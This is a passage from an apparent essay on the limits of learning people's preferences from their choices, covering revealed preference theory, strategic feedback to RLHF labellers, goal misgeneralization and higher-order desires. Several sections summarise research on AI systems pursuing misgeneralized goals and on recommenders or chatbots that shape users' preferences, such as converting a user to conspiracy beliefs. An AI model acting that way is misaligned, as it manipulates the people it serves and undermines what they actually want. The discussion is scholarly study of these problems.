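Watching Alice play other hands may not help, because even if she wants Bob, she may have played to win earlier so that he would enjoy beating her more. Asking her may not help either. Armstrong points out that people have strong motives to mislead others about their sexual preferences and their poker strategies, and that confessing a desire can make it impossible to fulfil. One reader added that Alice may not know what she wants, and may decide afterwards that she wanted whatever she got.

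Armstrong later conceded part of the point in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, accepting that an observer could normally tell the two Alices apart by how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she confesses to her closest friends, or what she does after seeing his cards. But an observer who interprets these signs is already making normative assumptions, which rule out an agent that loves Bob but always acts as a money-lover would. Because people largely share these assumptions, Armstrong thinks the problem is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A commenter objected that finding out what people assume about one another is no easier than finding out what they want. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think either was hopeless.

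Somebody could also test Alice's belief separately by privately letting her choose between getting £10 if Bob has the better hand and getting £10 if he doesn't. Her choice shows what she expects, as long as she would rather have £10 than not and Bob never hears about it. The test assumes that she likes money when nothing else is at stake, and Beck notes that nobody can derive beliefs from behaviour without already knowing something about preferences. But the assumption is modest, and a machine that could make it would learn a good deal about Alice.

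### Can economists do without beliefs?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a strict version of revealed preference in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They treat a utility function as a compact description of how somebody chooses, and they argue that economists should judge their models by choices, not by evidence about the brain. On this view, an economist who says that the man with the petrol "prefers" it is making no claim about his mind, so the fact that he doesn't really want petrol is no objection.

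Defining a person's preferences as whatever they choose may be reasonable for economists who want to predict what people buy, although their predictions are likely to fail whenever people discover that they chose by mistake. But it is a bad definition for a machine that is supposed to give people what they want. If "he prefers the liquid in that bottle" means only that he picks it, the machine has no reason to pour him another glass.

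Thoma (2020) makes a more limited claim in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. She accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe the options people face. The description has to match what the person believes about the options and include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present. On this view, Sam's option was "a spoonful of what looks like avocado cream", and his choice does reveal a preference for that. Economists can still treat the preference as a pattern in his choices, without any theory of his motives.

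Beck objects that the second condition brings the motives back in. The features that change a person's choice are the ones he cares about, so an economist who lists them has already used information about his preferences under another name. This seems right, but the household machine would have a problem even if Thoma were right. She is defending a method for economics, and her descriptions cover only what the person believes he is choosing. A machine could satisfy a preference for "what he takes to be gin" with petrol in a gin bottle. To serve him properly, it has to work out that he wants the drink to *be* gin, which the record of his choices doesn't show.

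### Other people's eyes

Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that a person's choices would fail to reveal her preferences even if an observer could take her beliefs as given. Social pressure is one reason to agree. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term *preference falsification* in 1987 for misrepresenting what you want because of pressure from others, and developed the theory in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Someone who falsifies a preference does more than keep quiet, since she acts as if she had a preference she doesn't have. Tactical voting in a private booth is different because there is nobody to impress.

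In Kuran's theory, a person weighs the reputation she gains by going along with others against the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. The gain depends on how many people appear to be on each side. If a vocal minority shames supporters of a reform, some of them will pretend to oppose it. The remaining supporters then look fewer, so more of them give way, until most people publicly oppose a reform that most privately want. But once enough people speak out, others find it safe to join them, and public opinion can reverse within weeks. This is how Kuran explained the sudden collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. A machine that learned a citizen's preferences from her public behaviour would have recorded years of consistent support for the government and then an abrupt change, although what she wanted might have stayed the same.

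Researchers can estimate how common such falsification is with a list experiment, which randomly divides people into two groups. People in the first group see a list of three politicians, for example, and say how many they support, but not which ones. The second group does the same with one sensitive name added to the list, so nobody has to say directly whether they support that politician. If the first group's average is 1.2 and the second's is 2.0, about 80% of people support the added politician.

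In early 2015, the political scientist Timothy Frye and three colleagues used this method in Russia. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017) reports their estimate that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten percentage points of the share who said so when asked directly. When they repeated the study between late 2020 and mid-2022, the estimates were 10 to 20 points below the direct answers. But they also tested the method on lists where nobody had a reason to lie, and found that longer lists tend to lower people's counts anyway. The later gap may therefore come from the method, from falsification or from both, so Putin's real support is uncertain.

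List experiments measure what people say, but the same pressure affects choices that others can see, such as whether to attend a rally or what to order at lunch with colleagues. List experiments also hide each person's answer by design, so they give a proportion for the whole group but can't show whether Mira in particular is pretending. A machine can do better by giving more weight to what she does when she is alone, provided she doesn't regard the machine as an audience.

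People may also act against their wishes because they think they ought to, even when nobody is pressing them. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's suffering upsets her and she helps them partly to feel better. She acts from commitment when she chooses what she thinks is right, even though she expects that another choice would leave her better off.

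Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that this was unfair, the second asks which he would have taken. He says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend happy. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, while wanting the large one. If he consistently took small apples for years, a machine that inferred his preferences from his choices would conclude that he prefers small apples.

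Defenders of a broader notion of preference can reasonably reply that the boy does prefer taking the small apple. According to Beck, Hausman's later work treats a preference as a ranking based on everything the person considers relevant, including duty. On that view, nobody with correct beliefs about the options chooses against her preferences. This usage is coherent, but it makes the machine's job harder. The boy prefers *taking* the small apple and *being given* the large one. If the machine reaches into the bowl on his behalf while his friend waits, it should probably take the small apple, as he would. If it is handing out apples to please him, it should give him the large one, but his own choices are evidence only about the first case.

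### Why people would distort their behaviour

Once people know that a machine will act on their choices, some of them will gain by choosing differently. The clearest cases involve several people with competing wishes. For example, Armstrong's model in *CEV-inspired models* rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. A commenter pointed out that people would gain by flattening the ends of their utility functions, so that the steepest part lay around the outcomes they expected.

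Suppose the household machine uses this rule to choose a snack for Mira and her flatmate. Mira likes crisps best, then nuts, then fruit, and her flatmate likes nuts best.

| Snack | Mira's true score | Score she feigns | Flatmate's score | Honest total | Distorted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Nuts | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Fruit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

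If both choose honestly, the machine buys nuts. If Mira leaves every bag of nuts untouched for a month, the machine infers that she dislikes them almost as much as fruit and buys crisps. Her flatmate can respond by refusing all crisps, which lowers the total for crisps to 1 and puts nuts ahead again at 1.1. If both exaggerate as much as they can, crisps and nuts tie, and the machine no longer has the information about strength of preference that the rule was meant to use.

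Another rule wouldn't necessarily solve this. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, Armstrong proves that any rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome for two people, and treats them symmetrically, sometimes rewards a liar. In one of his cases, Mira's favourite option is worth 1 to her and 0 to her flatmate, the flatmate's favourite is worth 0 to her and 1 to the flatmate, and a compromise is worth 0.95 to each. An honest Mira gets the compromise. If she claims that it is worth only 0.4 to her, a rule that equalises their claimed scores will draw lots, with a probability of 20/31 for the compromise and 11/31 for her favourite. Her real average is then

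$$\tfrac{20}{31}\cdot 0.95 + \tfrac{11}{31}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{30}{31} \approx 0.97.$$

She gains 0.02, and her flatmate's average falls from 0.95 to 0.61. For the lie to work, she has to know the options and her flatmate's scores, as Armstrong acknowledged in reply to a reader, and if she guessed wrong she could end up worse off. Tossing a coin and letting the winner decide would remove the incentive to lie, but the winner would take their own favourite, so each would expect 0.5 instead of 0.95. *Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem* suggests that this is typical, since the only bargaining rules that give nobody a reason to lie seem to be variants of picking a dictator at random.

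A reader of *CEV-inspired models* asked whether the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies here. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it separately in the 1970s. A voting rule is *strategyproof* if honesty is always at least as good for each person as lying. The theorem covers rules that select a single winner without using chance, when at least three options could win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always selects one particular person's favourite. Under any other such rule, somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking, for example by voting for her second choice to keep out her third.

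### Strategic feedback to language models

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems trained on people's comparisons of answers. The developer estimates a reward function for each of these people, called labellers, and trains the system to do well by all of them on average. In one of the paper's examples, with the qualities named here for illustration, the first labeller cares only about how detailed an answer is and the second only about how friendly it is. Answer A scores ½ for detail and ½ for friendliness, and answer B scores ¾ for detail and 0 for friendliness. If both labellers are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is ¾, so the system gives answer A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her. A's total then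 falls to ½, the system gives answer B, and her own benefit rises from ½ to ¾.

In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. Strategyproof methods prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, the worst-case result of any such method is at most $1/k$ as good for the group as the best possible result. With ten labellers, the group could get only a tenth of the possible benefit. They show that any strategyproof training method can be turned into a voting rule. A version of the theorem that allows for chance then leaves only two kinds of rule. One always follows a particular labeller, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the other always chooses between the same two options, which may both be nearly worthless.

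As a partial remedy, they propose taking the median of the labellers' estimated weights for each feature instead of the average. If three labellers give detail weights of 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the third exaggerates hers to 100. Because the weights are estimates, a labeller may still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as she compares more answers. The result approaches the best possible one as the number of labellers and the amount of data per labeller grow. This doesn't contradict the $1/k$ limit, because it relies on an extra assumption, roughly that developers can adjust each feature of the system's behaviour independently of the others. That assumption is doubtful for language models, because more detailed answers are usually longer. The results are mathematical, so they don't show how often labellers misreport.

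With a single labeller, the trade-off disappears because the limit of $1/k$ becomes 1 and the "dictator" is the person the machine is supposed to serve. If a machine worked only for Mira and could infer her preferences perfectly, she would have no reason to mislead it.

### What listeners do when they think a machine is learning

Real machines infer preferences crudely, which gives even a single user a reason to adjust her behaviour. Suppose Mira's music app suggests a song she enjoys. The song is worth 3 to her, but if she listens to it, she expects the app to follow it with ten similar songs worth 1 each. If she skips it, she expects ten songs worth 2 each. Listening is worth 3 + 10 = 13 in total and skipping is worth 20, so she skips a song she likes. She will do the same every time, and the app will record a consistent dislike.

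Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people plan ahead like this. In their model, a naive user responds to each song $z$ with whatever behaviour $b$ gives her the most immediate enjoyment, $U(z,b)$. A strategic user maximises the expected total

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(z_t, b_t),$$

knowing that what she does now affects which songs come later. What a naive user does depends only on the song. What a strategic user does also depends on how she thinks the algorithm works.

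In one study, researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom 657 remained in the analysis. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, some were told that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, some were told that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest were told neither. The songs were random for everyone. People told that likes and dislikes would count more used the like and dislike buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time would count more.

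In a separate comparison, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Those who expected recommendations pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They were probably not just trying to please the experimenters, because they also clicked more on controls that the instructions never mentioned, such as pause. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do similar things on real platforms, such as ignoring songs they like or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

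This is good evidence that the same taste can produce quite different records. It isn't evidence that anybody lied, because a listener who presses "like" twice as often may mean it every time. The main danger is that the platform will misinterpret the record. If it treats a missing "like" as indifference, it will underestimate how much people enjoy the music when they believe that only listening time counts. If a company changes its algorithm, its old data may also no longer predict what users do.

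### Showing and doing

Many of these listeners were teaching the machine: they gave up some enjoyment to help it learn their tastes correctly. Someone who acts *literally* does what she would do if no one were learning from her, while someone who teaches chooses actions partly for what they will convey. Suppose Mira takes crisps every evening for two weeks so that the machine learns she prefers them, although she would have liked fruit on a few of those evenings. A machine that assumes she is acting literally will stop buying fruit. A machine that assumes she is teaching can make the opposite mistake. If she takes fruit twice in ten evenings, it may infer that she is telling it to keep fruit in the house, when she was only leaving the last packet of crisps for her flatmate.

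The 2016 paper that introduced assistance games had already shown that a person can sometimes help a robot more by teaching than by doing the task as well as she can. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan asked what a robot should assume if it doesn't know which she is doing. They considered games in which human and robot get the same payoff. Write $H_L$ for a human who acts literally and $R_L$ for the robot that responds best to her. Write $H_T$ for a human who teaches, by responding best to $R_L$, and $R_T$ for the robot that responds best to $H_T$. Then the payoffs satisfy

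$$U(H_L,R_T) \leq U(H_L,R_L) \leq U(H_T,R_L) \leq U(H_T,R_T).$$

Each step follows from one of the definitions. No robot does better with a literal human than $R_L$, no human does better with $R_L$ than $H_T$, and no robot does better with $H_T$ than $R_T$. The best result comes when the human teaches and the robot expects it, and the worst when the robot expects teaching from a human who isn't teaching. A robot that takes people literally never does worse than it does with a literal human, so it is the safer choice. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported this and showed that the benefits of expecting teaching are fragile.

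Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Olivier Sigaud and Mohamed Chetouani later showed a further benefit of cooperation between teacher and learner. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), they found that a learner that expects to be taught picks up goals faster from a teacher that is trying to teach, especially when there are few demonstrations. However, both the teacher and the learner were artificial, so each could rely on the other to cooperate.

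Milli and Dragan's proof assumes a teacher who knows how the robot learns, but the listeners studied by Cen and colleagues had only a sentence of instructions and their memories of other music apps to go on. Someone who misunderstands how a machine learns may teach it less well than if she had just listened to the songs she liked, and the guarantee for the literal robot doesn't cover her. A designer can reduce this risk by telling Mira how the household machine learns from her, but that would also make it easier for her to mislead it about the nuts.

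## Situations no one has chosen in before

Even if Mira's choices never conflict and always show what she wants, the household machine will eventually have to act in a situation her record doesn't cover. Economists have worked out how much a perfectly consistent record implies about such cases.

### What old purchases imply about new ones

A shopper buys only tea and coffee. In one week tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and she spends £10 on six packets of tea and two of coffee. In another week tea costs £2 and coffee £1, and she spends £10 on two packets of tea and six of coffee. In a third week both cost £1 and she has £8 to spend. How much tea will she buy?

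Let $a$ be the number of packets of tea, so that she buys $8-a$ packets of coffee. At the first week's prices this would have cost

$$a + 2(8-a) = 16 - a.$$

Suppose she buys $a$ packets of tea and $8-a$ of coffee today. If $a$ is more than 6, this purchase would have cost less than the £10 she spent in the first week, so her choice that week shows that she prefers six teas and two coffees. But those cost exactly £8 today, so she would be turning down the bundle she prefers. At the second week's prices, the new purchase would have cost $2a + (8-a) = 8 + a$, which rules out values of $a$ below 2 in the same way. Any value of $a$ from 2 to 6 is consistent with her past purchases.

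Varian (1982) showed in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* how to forecast purchases without assuming a particular formula for utility. To predict a single amount, a designer has to assume a formula. For example, the utility function $a^{0.37} + b^{0.37}$, where $b$ is the number of packets of coffee, fits both of the shopper's purchases and predicts that she will now buy four packets of each. By Afriat's theorem, for any other amount between 2 and 6, there is a utility function that fits the two purchases just as well and predicts that amount.

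More purchases can narrow the range. If the shopper once spent £20 on four packets of each when tea cost £2 and coffee £3, the same reasoning rules out more than four packets of tea. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, applied a refined version of the method to British household spending on three broad groups of goods. They found "surprisingly tight bounds" for new prices within the span of those already observed. They also proved that a further observation helps only if its budget line cuts through the remaining range. In one of their examples, purchases observed at prices far from the new ones narrow the range more than purchases at very close prices, which don't narrow it at all.

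The method doesn't help with a good that has never been on sale. Suppose the shop starts selling cocoa, also at £1. The shopper has never been able to choose a bundle with cocoa in it, so her past choices are consistent with her spending nothing on it or all £8. If she buys even a little, those choices no longer limit how much tea she might buy either.

Economists can recover some limits by assuming that people value products only for their characteristics. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products Using a Simple Linear Program*, uses a model of this kind to put bounds on the value of ecological improvements. To see how it could work for Mira, suppose she values snacks only for crunch and sweetness:

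| Snack | Crunch | Sweetness |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2 | 2 |
| Banana | 0 | 3 |
| Carrot | 3 | 0 |
| Dried mango (new) | 1 | 4 |

She has chosen an apple over a banana and a banana over a carrot. If $c$ and $s$ are the values she places on a unit of crunch and a unit of sweetness, her choices imply $2c + 2s \geq 3s$ and $3s \geq 3c$, so $s$ lies between $c$ and $2c$. Dried mango is then worth between 1.25 and 1.5 times as much to her as an apple, although she has never seen any. This calculation relies on somebody's decision that only crunch and sweetness matter. If she also cares about how mango sticks to her teeth, her choices among the other three snacks don't show how much she would value it.

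### Goals that match until something unusual happens

On every night in the machine's records, Mira shuts her bedroom door at eleven, silences her phone and ignores it until seven. Both of these reward functions fit:

| Night | Act | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Let her sleep | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | Wake her | 0 | 0 |
| Fire | Let her sleep | 1 | 0 |
| Fire | Wake her | 0 | 1,000 |

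There has never been a fire, so nothing Mira has done favours B over A, and more ordinary nights would not change that. Gabriel worried that the data leave out emergencies like this, which include some of the choices that matter most morally.

A machine can predict that someone who has never been in a fire would want to get out of one, because other people have been in fires and wanted to get out. By learning from many people, it can fill many of the gaps in one person's record, provided it assumes that she resembles the others. This works less well where people differ, as they do about whether to be kept alive on a ventilator, and it can't work for a situation that nobody has faced.

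Artificial agents can pursue the wrong goal when conditions differ from those in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to reach a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Another agent was trained to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training fitted "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well, so an observer who had watched only the training could not have known which goal it would pursue. These agents learned from a reward that the researchers supplied, but a machine that learns from a person's choices faces the same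 ambiguity.

A few unusual training cases can make a large difference. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another group repeated the game and reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a fairly large region before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

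Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when situations that expose a wrong goal are too rare to ensure that training corrects it. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which pursuing the wrong goal would lower the reward. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet this standard. For example, if Mira's home catches fire on one night in 10,000 and the machine only has to come within 1% of the best score, a machine that always lets her sleep passes easily.

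They propose having an adversary search for the situations in which the agent falls furthest short, and training the agent on those. They prove that an agent trained this way comes close to the best possible result in any situation the adversary could have found. In their experiments, agents trained with current versions of the method pursued the wrong goal less often than ordinarily trained agents, but still did so sometimes. The proof assumes that the trainer can supply the correct reward in the cases the adversary finds. That assumption fails for a machine that learns from Mira's record, because even if the adversary comes up with the fire, it can't supply the choice she would make in it.

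A machine that knew Mira's goals could still fail to predict her choices in new conditions if it did not know what she believed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives bounds like Varian's for an AI agent whose goal is known. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work on ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Depending on what the AI believes about causes, the advantage it sees in one treatment over the other could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

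These gaps matter more as machines become more capable, because a capable machine can bring about situations further from anything on record. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions an extremely capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. The result covers objectives fitted to people's choices. Since a choice between two given options conveys at most one bit, the designer would need at least as many such choices as bits. The conditions are strong, since almost all outcomes have to be close to worthless by the designer's standards, while random behaviour has to be fairly safe. The proof also assumes a fixed objective, so it doesn't cover a machine that keeps learning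 what people want. Under the same conditions, an agent with suitably limited capabilities gives valuable results.

### Asking what she would choose

When a person's past choices don't cover a new situation, the obvious approach is to work out what she would choose in it. Armstrong's three-step model does this with its "hypothetical revealed preferences". The machine can ask her or simulate asking her.

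Suppose scientists develop a treatment that removes the need for sleep. Mira might accept it if the machine describes it as eight extra hours a day, but refuse if the machine tells her that she will never dream again, though both descriptions are true. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem suggests that such effects can be large. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites survey research in which the order of the questions also changed people's answers. Even if the machine gave Mira both descriptions, it would have to put one first, and that could affect her choice.

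So the machine would find a separate hypothetical choice for each way of describing the case and ordering the options. If Mira gave the same answer under every fair description, that would be good evidence of what she wants. If her answers differed, the designer would have to decide which description to trust, and would then be making part of the choice for her.

A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* suggested imitating how people buy a car or a house. The machine would offer a broad range of options, let the person pick a few, offer alternatives close to those, and let her go back "a step or ten" whenever she liked. This would catch many answers that depended on how the machine first phrased the question, but it would help least with choices she can't take back.

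### A hidden answer, or none yet

A person's answer might change with the question for two reasons. Mira may have a preference about the treatment that each question measures with some error. The machine should then ask in many different ways and combine the answers. Or she may have no preference until she makes up her mind. In that case, better questions won't uncover one, and a machine that claims to report what she "really" wants would be making it up.

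Paul Slovic, who ran the betting experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, defended a version of the second view in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, arguing that people often construct a preference when asked for it. On this view, the students who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one had no settled ranking for either method to reveal. They constructed one answer when choosing and another when pricing.

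The economist Charles Plott, who had tried to eliminate these reversals, later gave a different account, in which people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. The two accounts may apply to different cases. According to research that Kanwal and Tran cite, making a choice changes how people value the options mostly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. Mira has eaten crisps for years, so she probably has a preference about them that the machine can discover. She has had no practice at living without sleep, so under Plott's account, the machine has little reason to expect her to have a settled preference about it.

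*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which an irrelevant number influenced what people would pay. Ariely later described one in which 55 marketing students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then bid for the products in an auction. Students with higher digits bid more. The 20% of students with the highest digits bid about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for the 20% with the lowest digits.

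After the first price, people's valuations were orderly, and they offered more for things that were noticeably better or larger. Someone like this could pass all the economists' tests of consistency even though the general level of her prices depended on a number unrelated to her tastes. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the demand curves economists estimate from market data need not reveal consumers' true preferences.

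One reply is that the students didn't know what the goods were worth or what they could resell them for, so they relied on any number available. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes an experiment meant to address this. Researchers played people a sample of an unpleasant sound through headphones, then asked how much money they would accept to hear more. The participants knew what the sound was like and couldn't resell it. The irrelevant numbers still affected their answers, and the effect didn't shrink with experience.

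The size of the effect is less certain. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the experiments, interpreted their result as a failure to find the effect, and urged caution about surprising first findings. In a post on the blog Data Colada about the then forthcoming article, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Even if the effect is as large as it first appeared, it matters more for some decisions than for others. If the machine only has to pick which of two wines Mira would rather have, an arbitrary starting price may do no harm, because she will still offer more for the one she thinks is better. If it has to decide how much of her money to spend on wine, the starting price matters a great deal.

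The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, and also change what she cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman can't imagine beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't base her choice on that. She may later be glad she had the child, but partly because doing so changed her standards.

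Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can make such choices in the same way as other uncertain ones. Suppose Mira learns from parents like her that she has a 70% chance of a life she would value at 10 and a 30% chance of one she would value at 2. The weighted average is 7.6, so she should have a child if she values her life without one at 6. She can therefore choose sensibly without imagining parenthood, but she still needs to know whose values to use in setting the numbers. Pettigrew thinks she has to give some weight to her present self and some to her future selves, and her past choices may not be enough to determine how much.

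A person's future self may not be happier than the present one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by adapting an example from Derek Parfit to an AI assistant. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet. A machine that acts on what he wants now would encourage him, while one that acts on what he would want later would leave him alone.

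### When different kinds of evidence disagree

If people's choices don't settle a new case, a designer can look at what people say they want, what they regret or enjoy, and what they would conclude after a procedure such as extrapolation. In everyday life, these tend to agree with each other and with what people choose. Someone who regrets a meal usually says so and orders something else next time.

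Armstrong argues that this agreement depends on ordinary conditions. He compares it to a town whose only weather is bright sunshine and snowstorms. There, air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature change together, so people can tell the weather from any one of them. When rainstorms and cloudy days arrive, the measurements no longer change together. A powerful machine would create new conditions, including some that people want, such as a world without extreme poverty. After the sleep treatment, Mira might renew it every year, tell her friends that she misses dreaming, and feel no regret, while a wiser Mira would have refused it. A designer would then need a standard for choosing which evidence to follow, and none of the four methods supplies one. Armstrong concludes that designers need a theory of what human values are.

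He adds that the methods already fail in ordinary cases. In 1919, some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose at baseball, so their play didn't reveal a preference for winning. People don't expect candid answers in a courtroom, and they pay to be frightened by films. Most people can tell when to disregard such evidence, but nobody has turned that skill into a rule a machine could follow.

One reader of Armstrong's argument objected that extrapolation differs from other instruments, because some versions of it put simulated people in an ideal environment to work out what human values are. If they succeeded, their answer would track those values even in extreme conditions, and if they failed, it was hard to see who could do better. Armstrong replied that such groups can go wrong in ways people can already foresee. Social pressure could distort their conclusions, or the people could change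 so much that their judgement could no longer be trusted. They might also notice a problem only after they had altered themselves. He thought designers could safely leave technical problems to these wiser successors, but should work on the question of values first. This division of labour is reasonable, but it assumes that people can make progress on that question now.

Another reader suggested combining several methods that fail in different ways, since for most questions the average of fifty amateurs' estimates is more accurate than a single expert's. Averaging works when the estimates scatter around a true answer, so it should help if Mira has a hidden preference about the treatment. If she has none, the average of what she does, says and regrets is only a compromise between different ways of constructing a preference.

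### Machines that shape the preferences they read

In an unfamiliar situation, the machine often describes the options, decides which to show first and quotes the first price. If Mira forms a preference in response, the machine then observes a preference it helped create.

Carroll and colleagues built this possibility into the standard model of sequential decisions by letting the person's reward function change with what the machine does. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and gives the first one a score of −100. It turns him into a believer, and he scores each one after that at 100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, a system that shows him a conspiracy theory in each of $H$ rounds collects

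$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

This is positive whenever there are more than two rounds, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case. But if he was already a believer when the machine first studied him, the same rule would make the machine keep him a believer. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient, Charlie, wants while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages that thinking, even though he would have come to question it. They compared eight objectives for a machine whose user's preferences can change. Each either led to influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the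 machine would often do nothing.

No amount of additional data about Bob would remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues show that other stories fit the same numbers, and in some of them the influence seems welcome. A man might dislike his first few piano lessons and later be glad that somebody kept him at it. His record could look exactly like Bob's, so something other than the record has to distinguish good influence from bad.

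Some evidence suggests that existing platforms affect their users in this way. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, researchers had people leave Facebook before the 2018 American elections, which reduced their political polarisation and improved their reported well-being. The first result is about mood, which may pass within the day. The second suggests that the platform had also been affecting attitudes, although it doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of seeing the news and other people's posts.

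Kanwal and Tran accept that machines will influence what people want, and propose five limits on that influence. A machine should not increase conflict among a person's wants, goals and values. It should leave her with a life she endorses at the end, keep its influence on her preferences small and gradual, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Bob's case shows why one limit would not be enough. He ends up a convinced believer who approves of what happened, so requiring his later endorsement would not protect him, but the limits on influence and false belief would.

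The limit on influence compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, and caps both the total difference and the change at each step. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the baseline, the measure of difference and the size of the caps. For snacks, a designer could use what Mira would prefer if she had never had a household machine. This baseline is harder to use for the sleep treatment if she would never have heard of it without the machine, because she would then have no opinion about it to compare with her current one.

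## Giving higher-order desires priority

The household machine has recorded Mira taking crisps on most evenings and ordering fruit every Sunday, but the record doesn't show which pattern the machine should follow. If Mira wishes she didn't want crisps, the machine could follow that wish. A *higher-order desire*, which alignment writers also call a meta-preference, is a desire about one's own desires or ways of choosing. To give such desires priority, the machine needs information only about what the actual Mira thinks of her own wants, not a model of a wiser or better-informed Mira.

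### Three addicts

The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act her "will". She has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

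Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may make sure that he can't. A machine that gave him the drug would not satisfy any of his desires.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts, each with a craving he cannot resist. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it every time. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he has a second-order volition to act on the desire to abstain. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving faded he would try to bring it back. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. All three take the drug at every opportunity, so a machine that recorded only their drug-taking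 would attribute the same preference to each.

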